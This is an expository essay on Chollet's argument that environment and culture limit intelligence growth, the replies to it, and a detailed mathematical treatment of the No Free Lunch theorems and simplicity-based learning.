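# Do Environment and Culture Limit the Growth of Intelligence? The Argument and the No Free Lunch Theorem

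## What does it mean to say that environment and culture limit intelligence?

Some researchers hold that a mind's abilities depend on much more than its architecture, which is the design of the learning system itself (a brain's inherited structure, or a machine's network and learning algorithm). Those abilities also depend on context: senses and a body, surroundings to act in, an upbringing, and the tools and culture that earlier generations left behind. In 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued from this view that no machine can rapidly outpace humanity merely by improving its own architecture. He called his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility".

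The idea he was attacking comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

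In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as a series of premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards (within decades) AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. It also holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention, which would stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones. Chalmers left open whether a shortage of resources is a defeater or shows that a system never had the capacity. Much of Chollet's case concerns this question, because he thinks that a brilliant machine in an otherwise unchanged world would lack the capacity.

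### Chollet's argument in steps

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay passage by passage. Laid out in order, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a property of a single agent, a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without limit whatever its situation.
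2. No such general ability exists. Every problem-solver suits particular problems, whether it is a Go program, an octopus or a person. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem here, a result about how problem-solving methods perform across all possible problems.
3. A mind also needs the body and upbringing that fit it. Chollet imagines a human brain in an octopus's body, and he points to children who grew up without human company.
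4. So nobody can make an agent arbitrarily more intelligent by tuning its brain alone, any more than a faster conveyor belt alone raises a factory's output. Mind, senses and environment have to develop together.
5. At present the environment, and not the brain, is the bottleneck. If brains were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs would solve the great open problems and gain extraordinary control over their circumstances, which Chollet says they don't.
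6. Most human intelligence sits outside brains, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. Civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and a single AI will be no more able than a single person to create something greater than itself.
7. Civilization has been improving itself in this way for a long time. Such systems meet bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so their progress tends to be linear or to level off. Science is Chollet's main example.
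8. AI will therefore join a process that is already under way, and the process will continue at roughly its present pace.

The strength of Chollet's claim changes as he develops it. In the conveyor-belt passage, he denies only that intelligence can grow *arbitrarily* through changes to the brain, which hardly anyone would dispute. Later he writes that our environment "puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be", even an individual with a superhuman brain. By the end he is making a forecast about speed.

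### Dependence, ceilings and pace

The statement that environment and culture limit intelligence can mean three things. The dependence claim is that intelligence cannot develop or work without a suitable context. The ceiling claim adds that context sets an upper limit that no improvement in architecture can raise. The slow-growth claim is that intelligence can increase only gradually, because context has to change too.

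Chollet's factory shows why the dependence claim does not deliver the other two. Suppose that everything the factory sells must pass along a conveyor belt and through a paint booth. If the belt can carry $b$ items an hour and the booth can paint $p$, the factory's output is

$$\min(b, p).$$

If a factory's belt carries 100 items an hour to a booth that can paint only 60, the factory produces 60 an hour, and a faster belt adds nothing. Chollet has this situation in mind. If the booth could paint 600 an hour, the factory would depend on it just as much, since it could sell nothing without it. But doubling the belt's speed would now double output, and the owner could keep speeding up the belt until output had grown sixfold. The factory's dependence on the booth shows that a limit exists, but not whether the factory is near it.

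A ceiling also doesn't determine how fast growth is. Growth could be fast despite a ceiling, since the owner might take the belt from 100 items to 600 in one afternoon. It could also be slow without a ceiling, if engineers improved the belt and booth together by one percent a year forever. To predict the speed, we would need to know how long a better booth takes to build and whether the factory can build booths itself.

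Even the rule of the minimum is an assumption. It implies that strength in one part can never make up for weakness in another, but minds may not work that way. A good student, for example, gets more out of a poor textbook than a weak student does. If architecture and context multiplied, so that the result was $b \times p$, a mind with no context would still achieve nothing, but a better architecture would improve the result in any other context. Cases in which a child loses almost all human contact test the dependence claim, but they cannot distinguish the minimum from the product, because both rules give zero when context is zero. Testing for a ceiling requires holding context steady and varying the architecture.

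Chollet treats the bottleneck as a matter of fact rather than logic, since he writes that the environment is "currently" what holds human intelligence back. He never places the ceiling at human level, and in the same essay he allows that civilization may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single person. Because his ceiling rises as civilization develops, his conclusion depends mostly on the claim that growth is slow. In Chalmers's terms, slow growth would only prevent a vastly superhuman machine from arriving soon, whereas a low and fixed ceiling would rule it out altogether.

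### What the word "intelligence" refers to

Two definitions recur in the dispute. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, define intelligence by success. Their informal version, from *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), is an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that could apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots alike, and so they refused to tie it to any particular senses, goals or hardware. The formula they arrived at is

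$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward has a fixed bound. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit environment about a millionth. An agent therefore scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

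*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify giving simpler environments more weight. It is also hard to build a usable test from the formula because, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can approach the true value only in the limit.

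Two years after his essay, Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that we can learn little about a system from its skill at a task, because a developer can produce skill with built-in knowledge or with data. For example, given unlimited recorded play, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one in its memory could "solve" any video game while hardly generalizing. OpenAI Five, a real program, beat top human players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

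He therefore separates the learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" writes a "skill program" for a task. During training, the task presents a situation, the current program responds, and a scoring function returns a score and some feedback, which the system uses to write its next program. During evaluation, the finished program has to handle new situations. He attributes intelligence to the system, not the program, and defines it as how efficiently the system gains skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors (what it had before it started), its experience (how much practice it got) and the generalization difficulty (how far the new situations depart from the practice). If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

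Chollet offers this definition as a useful one, not the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition by performance may be so broad that existing AI systems meet it trivially. It adds that Chollet's may be too narrow in practice, because the abstract puzzles he designed to test it might measure aptitude for such puzzles rather than intelligence.

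The argument about context depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Chollet's 2017 essay describes a person of high potential who lived 10,000 years ago, spoke a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. This person knew far less than a modern schoolchild but, by the 2019 definition, was not necessarily less intelligent, because that definition adjusts for differences in experience. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the comparison seems to depend on when the test begins. Newborns from the two periods would presumably score alike, but adults would start with what their cultures had already taught them.

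Power over the world is a separate matter. Chollet's point about people with very high IQs is about what they achieve, which depends on money, allies, health and motivation. Legg and Hutter's measure leaves these out because an agent keeps its way of choosing actions from one environment to the next, but not its money.

Chollet therefore cannot have meant the word as he defined it in 2019 when he wrote in 2017 that the environment is the bottleneck to our *intelligence*. In his later terms, the claim is that poor surroundings limit a person's skill, knowledge or power, which is much easier to accept. It is still relevant to Good's forecast, because anyone who worries about an intelligence explosion cares about what machines will be able to do, and a lack of data or laboratories could hold back a machine that learns with perfect efficiency. But the claim no longer shows that such a machine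 is impossible. In his 2019 paper, Chollet in fact writes that there is "no *a priori* reason" to take human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and he allows for systems that generalize better than people do or over a wider range of tasks. He does reject an absolute scale like the one Legg and Hutter proposed. He thinks that a measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess for now.

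### Kelly's case against the ladder

Some months before Chollet's essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017). He wrote that people who expect superhuman AI picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals low on the scale, a genius higher up and plenty of room above. He found no support for this in zoology. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human could match. Kelly sees a mind as a bundle of many separate abilities, and the human mind as one unusual bundle among many possible ones. He adds an engineer's rule that a device built to do everything does each thing worse than a specialized one. He expected AI to develop into many strange kinds of mind that would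 be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

If Kelly is right, Chalmers's assumption that intelligence is comparable between systems fails. But even without a single scale, one mind can exceed another by being better at everything that matters. Kelly needs his rule about trade-offs to exclude this, and he supports the rule with an analogy. Machines as a class outdo people in strength, speed and precision, yet after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is only limited reassurance, because a factory owner can use all the machines together.

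Two other parts of the essay are closer to Chollet's position. Kelly questions whether the upper limit of intelligence is far above us, or above us at all. Physical quantities such as temperature and speed are finite, he says, so reason presumably is too. This argues for a ceiling on intelligence, but from an analogy with physics rather than from context, and it doesn't show where the ceiling is. Kelly also attacks "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. He argues that experiments on living cells take calendar time, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new. This supports a moderate version of the slow-growth claim, since Kelly agrees that AI will speed up discovery considerably and denies only that the results will be instant.

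He ended by admitting that he could be wrong and that the chance of a runaway superhuman AI was greater than zero. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found his essay unconvincing and said that machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually.

In his December 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky contested nearly every step of Chollet's essay. He quoted the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had objected to its use of the No Free Lunch theorem. In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) wrote that he had expected to dislike the essay but agreed with parts of it. He disagreed with its title and its claim that science advances at a steady linear pace.

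## What does the No Free Lunch theorem prove?

The No Free Lunch theorem that Chollet cited is a family of results about methods of learning and searching. The physicist David Wolpert published the best-known ones in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. Roughly, they show that no method beats any other, or beats guessing, on average over every possible problem. The exact statements are narrower, and their assumptions differ.

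### Learning from examples

A supervised learner gets examples with their correct labels and then labels new cases. A spam filter, for instance, trains on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learners by their errors on cases outside the training examples. It proves that if every wrong label counts as one error, any two learners have the same average error on those cases across all the rules that could have produced the labels.

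An example with three inputs, A, B and C, shows why. Each input has the label 0 or 1, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible rules for labeling them. The learner is given the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One learner, "repeat the majority", predicts whichever label it has seen more often, or 1 if it has seen one of each. Another, "predict the opposite", always predicts the label that "repeat the majority" doesn't.

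| A | B | C | "Repeat the majority" predicts | "Predict the opposite" predicts | Right about C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | majority |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | opposite |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | opposite |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | majority |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | opposite |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | majority |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | opposite |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | majority |

Each learner is right under four of the eight rules, and no cleverer learner could do better. The rules come in pairs, such as 000 and 001, that agree on A and B but disagree on C. A learner has the same evidence under both rules of a pair, so however it reasons, it makes the same prediction under both, and that prediction is right for exactly one of them.

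The same counting works for any finite number of inputs and labels. Suppose there are $|X|$ inputs and $|Y|$ possible labels, and the learner has seen $m$ examples. Then $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ rules fit those examples, and on any unseen input each label occurs in an equal share of them. Whatever the learner predicts, its average error on unseen inputs is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|Y|}.$$

That error rate is 50 percent for two labels and 90 percent for ten. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove this version, a special case of Wolpert's. They also point out that its assumption is strange, because if all rules are equally likely, the examples contain no information about unseen cases. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as probable as a blue one. They prefer to give simple rules more weight.

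Wolpert applied his result to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. Researchers hold back some of their examples, train each method on the rest and keep the method that best predicts the held-back ones. This procedure is itself a way of learning from data, and so is its reverse, which keeps the method that predicts worst. Loosely speaking, each procedure beats the other under equally many rules.

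He also concluded that fitting the training data closely does not make a learner likely to predict well on other data, even if the learner is simple and has many examples. This does not contradict the guarantees of statistical learning theory, which concern a different probability. Suppose a learner considers only two rules, "every label is 0" and "every label is 1", and one of them fits 20 examples perfectly. If all possible labeling rules are equally likely, such a fit is rare, because only 2 of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 labels allow it. The guarantees rely on that rarity. Once the fit has occurred, however, the next label is still as likely to be 0 as 1. Wolpert had earlier concluded, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who trusts a learner because it fits its training data is making an assumption about the physical universe.

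The equality also depends on how Wolpert measures performance. He counts only unseen cases. If the test could include A and B as well as C, each with equal probability, a learner that remembered its examples would get 5/6 of answers right on average, while one that always answered 1 would get 1/2. The equality also requires every mistake to count the same. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that learners do differ on average under other scoring rules, such as squared error. With labels of 0 and 1, a learner that always answers 0.5 learns nothing from the examples, but its squared error is 0.25 on every case, whereas a learner that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5. Wolpert also found that, even under such rules, a learner does no better on average than a randomized version of itself.

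### Searching for the best option

A search method has a different job, which is to find a good option among many, such as the shortest delivery route, by trying options one at a time. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a problem as a function $f$ that gives every point in a finite set $X$ a value from a finite set $Y$. After each trial, the algorithm uses the values it has found so far to choose a point it has not yet tried. After $m$ trials it has an ordered list of $m$ values, $d$. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$ and any list $d$,

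$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every function from $X$ to $Y$.

If an algorithm makes no random choices, each function either produces the list or doesn't, so the sum counts the functions that produce it. We can work out that number without knowing the algorithm. The algorithm's first point is fixed, so the first value on the list must be the value of $f$ at that point. That value determines which point the algorithm tries second, and the second value on the list is the value of $f$ there. Continuing this way, the list fixes $f$ at exactly $m$ points and leaves it free everywhere else, so $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions produce the list, whichever algorithm is used. For example, with three points and the values 0 and 1, any search for a 1 succeeds on the first trial for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. The remaining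 function has no 1 to find. Wolpert and Macready show that the result also holds for algorithms that choose at random.

So any measure of success based on the list has the same average for every algorithm. Hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, is on average no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to the worst, or than picking points at random. One algorithm might still beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many. Wolpert and Macready discuss this possibility as a "head-to-head" distinction.

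Wolpert and Macready proved a similar theorem for functions that change during the search, averaged over all the ways the functions could change. But a particular kind of change can favour one algorithm. For example, if every value moves one place to the right after each trial, only an algorithm that also moves one place to the right will get the same value every time.

### When the search result holds

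The search theorem also holds for averages over some smaller sets of functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search algorithms perform equally over a set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set.

If one of four boxes contains a prize, there are four possible functions, one for each place the prize could be. Shuffling a function's values only moves the prize to another box, so this set of functions is closed under shuffling, and we need to open 2.5 boxes on average, whatever order we choose. If the prize is only ever in one of the first two boxes, the set is no longer closed. Finding the prize then takes 1.5 boxes on average if we start with those two, and 3.5 if we start from the other end. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial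 Local Search* (2021) explains that when the set is closed, every arrangement of the untried points' values is equally likely, even if a searcher knows how many of those points have each value.

This condition is not enough to make all learners equal at prediction. The rules 000 and 111 from the earlier example form a closed set, because shuffling identical values changes nothing, and every search finds the same values in whatever order it looks. But under both rules, "repeat the majority" predicts C correctly and "predict the opposite" gets it wrong. Learners are all equal only if each label is equally likely on the unseen case whatever the examples were, which is a stronger requirement than closure. The search theorem can therefore hold for a collection of problems on which some learners are far better than others.

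Closed sets are also rare, as Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, showed by counting them. Consider functions whose only values are 0 and 1. Shuffling never changes the number of 1s, and it can turn any function into any other with the same number. So a closed set must contain either all the functions with a given number of 1s or none of them. On three points there are four such groups: one function has no 1s, three have one, three have two, and one has three. Including or leaving out each group gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ non-empty closed sets, whereas the eight functions form $2^8 - 1 = 255$ non-empty sets in all. On four points there are five groups and 16 functions, so 31 of 65,535 sets are closed, or about one in 2,100. On eight points it is 511 out of roughly $10^{77}$. For any finite $X$ and $Y$, the number of closed sets is

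$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}} - 1.$$

Closed sets are rare, but they might still be the ones that matter, because nobody draws sets of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint gave a reason to doubt this. In most practical problems, neighbouring points have similar values. On a map of heights, for instance, the lowest point in a country does not lie one metre from the highest. Shuffling the heights could put the two side by side, so a set of realistic maps is not closed. The same reasoning applies to any set whose functions have fewer separate valleys than the maximum possible.

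The condition changes slightly when some functions are more probable than others. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that the equality then holds exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. A world could therefore contain far more 1s than 0s and still satisfy the theorem, so long as it favoured no particular arrangement of them. A distribution chosen at random has zero probability of meeting this condition. When the condition fails, it follows only that some algorithms differ on some measure, perhaps by very little.

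The theorem also assumes that an algorithm never tries the same point twice. Many practical algorithms revisit points, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this also breaks the permutation condition. Wolpert and Macready had dealt with this by counting only distinct trials.

### The exception for self-play

Wolpert and Macready themselves described a case in which some methods are better than others on average over all problems, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005). The case is self-play, in which players train against each other to produce a champion, who then meets an outside opponent. They judge the champion's strategy by the lowest payoff it could receive against any reply.

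In their example, the champion has two possible moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination pays the champion either 1/2 or 1. That makes 16 possible payoff functions. Suppose the players have tried one reply to each move in training, and move 1 paid 1/2 while move 2 paid 1. The worst payoff from move 1 is certain to be 1/2. The worst payoff from move 2 depends on the untried reply, which is equally likely to pay 1/2 or 1, so its expected value is 3/4 and the champion should choose move 2. Over all 16 functions, a champion that always picks the move with the better training result has an average worst payoff of 11/16, and one that picks the move with the worse result has an average of 9/16.

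The 1997 theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a score that depends only on the values found during the search, while the champion's score also depends on replies that nobody tried. Also, the possible worst payoffs are not equally likely, even if all payoff functions are. Both moves have a worst payoff of 1/2 in nine of the functions, but both guarantee a payoff of 1 in only one function. A bad result in training proves that a move is risky, which is useful information whatever the payoffs are. Move 2 kept its advantage of 1/4 even when Wolpert and Macready weakened the opponent by letting it know only some of the payoffs.

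In biological coevolution, however, species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion for a final contest. Wolpert and Macready concluded that the original theorem still holds there, provided that the process never revisits a combination it has already tried.

### Results that need no average

Averaging over all problems requires deciding how much weight each problem gets. Some No Free Lunch theorems avoid this decision. The philosopher Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes one from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook on machine learning. According to this theorem, every learner that sorts cases into two classes fails at some task at which another learner succeeds.

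The textbook theorem concerns the worst case, whereas Wolpert's concerns the average. In the three-input example, the worst-case result follows easily from the average one, because a learner that averages 50 percent must do no better than that under at least one rule. "Repeat the majority" fails when A and B have the label 0 and C has the label 1. A learner with that rule built in gets C right while ignoring its examples, so the learner that succeeds need not be a good learner in the ordinary sense. The learner that fails at this task could still succeed at almost every other without contradicting the textbook theorem.

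Belot's own results are stronger, because they show how common failure is. He considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and predicts each digit before seeing it. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. Every learning method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many, which is a larger infinity.

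Suppose a method eventually stops making mistakes on an infinite sequence of digits. From then on its predictions match the sequence, so the method and the earlier digits determine all the rest. Each sequence on which the method succeeds therefore corresponds to a finite opening string. There are only countably many finite strings, so the method can succeed on only countably many of the uncountably many infinite sequences.

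Belot also relaxed the test to allow mistakes that become vanishingly rare. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still a topologically negligible part of the set of all sequences. He got a similar result when he restricted both the methods and the sequences to those a computer program could produce, although he needed a more specialized definition of "negligible".

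No method is the best one. If we reverse all of a method's predictions, the reversed method succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. Given any method and any countable list of extra sequences, Belot also constructs a new method that learns everything the old one learns and everything on the list. The new method switches between the old method's predictions and predictions based on the list whenever it makes a mistake. If either source eventually makes only correct predictions, the switching eventually stops.

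So one learner can be better than another across the board. This is compatible with Wolpert's averages because a countable set of sequences has zero probability if every digit is a fair coin toss. Adding such a set to what a learner can learn therefore doesn't change its uniform average, however useful the addition is. In Belot's setting, every method can be improved, although every method also fails almost everywhere.

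### Time, growth and the actual world

Wolpert and Macready put performance measures based on clock time "outside the scope" of their results. Their theorems count trials. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of trials needed to find one of $n$ solutions among $|X|$ points as

$$\frac{|X|+1}{n+1},$$

if every arrangement of the solutions is equally likely. Finding one solution among a million points takes about 500,000 trials on average. The formula is the same whether a trial takes a year or a microsecond, so a faster machine would finish sooner without violating any theorem.

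The theorems also don't describe growth. A program that rewrites itself as it works is still an algorithm in their sense, because its history determines what it tries next. The theorems therefore apply to it, but they imply only that its average performance over all problems equals that of any other method. They don't limit how fast it can improve on the problems it actually faces, so the slow-growth claim needs other evidence.

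The remaining gap concerns which problems the world contains. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, then the probability that an algorithm $a$ finds a particular list of values is

$$P(d \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a)\,P(f).$$

Wolpert and Macready read this as a measure of alignment, meaning that an algorithm does well if it performs well on the problems that are likely to occur. They write that the problems practitioners face are certainly not all equally probable. But they add that knowing some structure exists is no reason to prefer a particular algorithm, because we have to know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that reflects it. To support this, they also average over all possible distributions $P(f)$, and the algorithms again come out equal. This second average weights all distributions equally, just as the first weighted all problems equally. We cannot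 learn from either average what $P(f)$ is in the actual world, or whether one learner could suit most of that distribution.

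## Does the theorem rule out a general intelligence?

In a passage that MIRI quotes, Chollet argues that the No Free Lunch theorem rules out a general intelligence. He writes that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that we can understand intelligence only in relation to a specific problem.

This inference assumes, though Chollet doesn't say so, that a general intelligence would have to beat chance on average over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally. People usually mean a system that can learn a very wide range of real-world tasks, and the theorem doesn't concern that range. The argument doesn't apply even to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment, because their formula gives simpler environments more weight.

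Scott Aaronson described the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem, and he called citing it to show the limits of AI "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky agreed, writing that human brains would also fail if the future bore no describable relation to the past. But people can function on the Moon, where nobody evolved, because what they learned on Earth about matter and motion still applies there. The world has structure, and a mind that can exploit much of that structure is general in the sense that matters to Good's forecast.

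### What generality costs

Yudkowsky illustrated this with predictors of coin flips. Before each flip, a predictor gives a probability of heads. One predictor always says 0.73 and another always says 0.5. A third uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, its probability of heads is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

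It therefore starts at 1/2, and after four heads in a row it still gives tails a probability of 1/6.

To compare the predictors, we can charge each of them $\log_2(1/p)$ bits per flip, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the side that came up. Even odds cost exactly one bit per flip. A predictor that is certain and right pays nothing, and a confident mistake is expensive. Over $n$ flips with $h$ heads, the total cost of Laplace's rule is $\log_2\left[(n+1)\binom{n}{h}\right]$ bits, whatever order the heads came in. Yudkowsky made the comparison in words, but the totals for 200 flips are easy to work out:

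| 200 flips | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 heads, 54 tails | 168.3 bits | 172.0 bits | 200 bits |
| 100 heads, 100 tails | 234.3 bits | 203.5 bits | 200 bits |
| 14 heads, 186 tails | 357.7 bits | 77.7 bits | 200 bits |
| Average over all possible sequences | 234.3 bits | 202.8 bits | 200 bits |

The fixed rule matches the first row exactly, since 146 is 73 percent of 200, yet Laplace's rule needs less than 4 bits more because it learns the bias quickly. If the coin is fair, Laplace's rule needs 3.5 bits more than a rule that assumes fairness from the start. If the coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time, the fixed rule does far worse than guessing, while Laplace's rule needs over 120 fewer bits than guessing.

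The last row corresponds to No Free Lunch. Under this way of scoring, predictors can differ in their average scores, but none can average better than even odds. Laplace's rule beats even odds on fewer than 3 percent of the possible sequences, the ones with at least 116 heads or at least 116 tails. If every sequence were equally likely, using the rule would be a mistake, but it would lose less than 3 bits in 200 on average. In a world that contains biased coins, the rule's generality is well worth that small loss.

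Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If heads and tails strictly alternate for 200 flips, it still needs 203.5 bits, because it only counts heads and tails. A person would notice the pattern almost at once. Yudkowsky therefore put predictors in a rough, informal order of generality: the fixed rule, Laplace's rule, a human, and an ideal method called Solomonoff induction, which can learn any pattern that a short program could generate. Each successive predictor does well in a wider variety of the environments that the real world tends to produce. A specialist can still beat a more general predictor in an environment that suits it, as the fixed rule did with the first coin.

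We can also calculate how much a predictor loses by becoming more general. Suppose it divides its initial weight equally between Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the flips will alternate, starting with heads. If they do alternate, it loses one bit in total instead of 203.5. On any other sequence, it loses exactly one bit more than Laplace's rule alone. If it divided its weight equally among a million hypotheses, it would lose at most about 20 bits more than the best of them, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$. The benefit disappears only if the predictor gives equal weight to all $2^{200}$ possible sequences, because it then loses 200 bits, the same as by guessing. So a learner can consider an enormous number of hypotheses, as long as it doesn't treat everything conceivable as equally plausible.

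### Simplicity as an inductive bias

Wolpert and Macready warned that it isn't enough to know that the world has some structure, because an algorithm has to suit the structure that is actually there. The most ambitious rule for a learner is to favour simple hypotheses and to measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

Lattimore and Hutter compare a string of a million 1s, which a few words describe completely, with the record of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe. Most strings are like the second, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in about 500,000 has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string. A uniform average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems that can't be described much more briefly than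 by listing their answers.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns the preference for simplicity into a method of prediction. It weights each computer program by the chance that random bits would produce it, so each extra bit halves the weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them, and the remaining programs predict what comes next in proportion to their weights. The arithmetic is the same as for the divided trust above, so if a 50-bit program generates the sequence, Solomonoff induction loses no more than about 50 bits in total, even over billions of digits. No real computer can carry out the method, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has produced no output for a while will ever produce more.

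In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved that weighting problems in this way gives some learners an advantage over guessing. Their learner is given the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs. If all those labels are 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it makes a constant guess that does no worse than chance. The rule "every label is 1" is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are. A rule that assigns 1 to every known input but 0 to one of the unknown ones must specify where the exception is, so its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The learner's expected error therefore falls below one half. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it shows that an advantage exists but not that it is large.

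They also proved something more useful about a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. If the examples are a small random share of a very large set, the learner's error on the remaining cases is at most roughly

$$\frac{2K(f)}{m},$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of the true rule in bits and $m$ is the number of examples. A rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples would give an error rate of about 2 percent, before adding some constants that the formula leaves out. The bound needs no assumption about how often simple rules occur, but it is worth something only when the rule is simple compared with the number of examples.

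A learner that prefers simple rules also needs a broad enough range of examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe 16 inputs, the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, each labeled with its first digit. A learner given only the first eight sees only the label 0. The simplest rule is then "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the examples were chosen by coin toss, the learner would probably find the right rule. Even an ideal preference for simplicity cannot make up for narrow experience, so this mathematics supports the dependence claim but undermines Chollet's use of the No Free Lunch theorem.

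### Do real problems and real networks share this bias?

A preference for simplicity helps only if real problems tend to be simple and real learners tend to prefer simple answers. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions on the neural networks of the time.

Goldblum and colleagues first tested how much a dataset's labels can be compressed. If ten labels are equally common, listing them takes about 3.3 bits per example. A trained network that predicts the labels can shorten the list, because only the differences from its predictions need to be recorded. To the length of this shorter list, they added the size of the compressed network and of the code needed to run it. The total was still well below the length of the plain list for most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of labelled images.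 Labels drawn uniformly at random can almost never be compressed this much, so the researchers could reject the idea that these labels came from a uniform distribution.

Another experiment tested convolutional networks on data they were not designed for. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which suits photographs. Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels then had no particular connection, but the networks still predicted well on new cases. Because the trained networks were highly compressible, the researchers could guarantee much of that performance. The networks were designed for images, but they evidently had a bias that was useful in other domains too.

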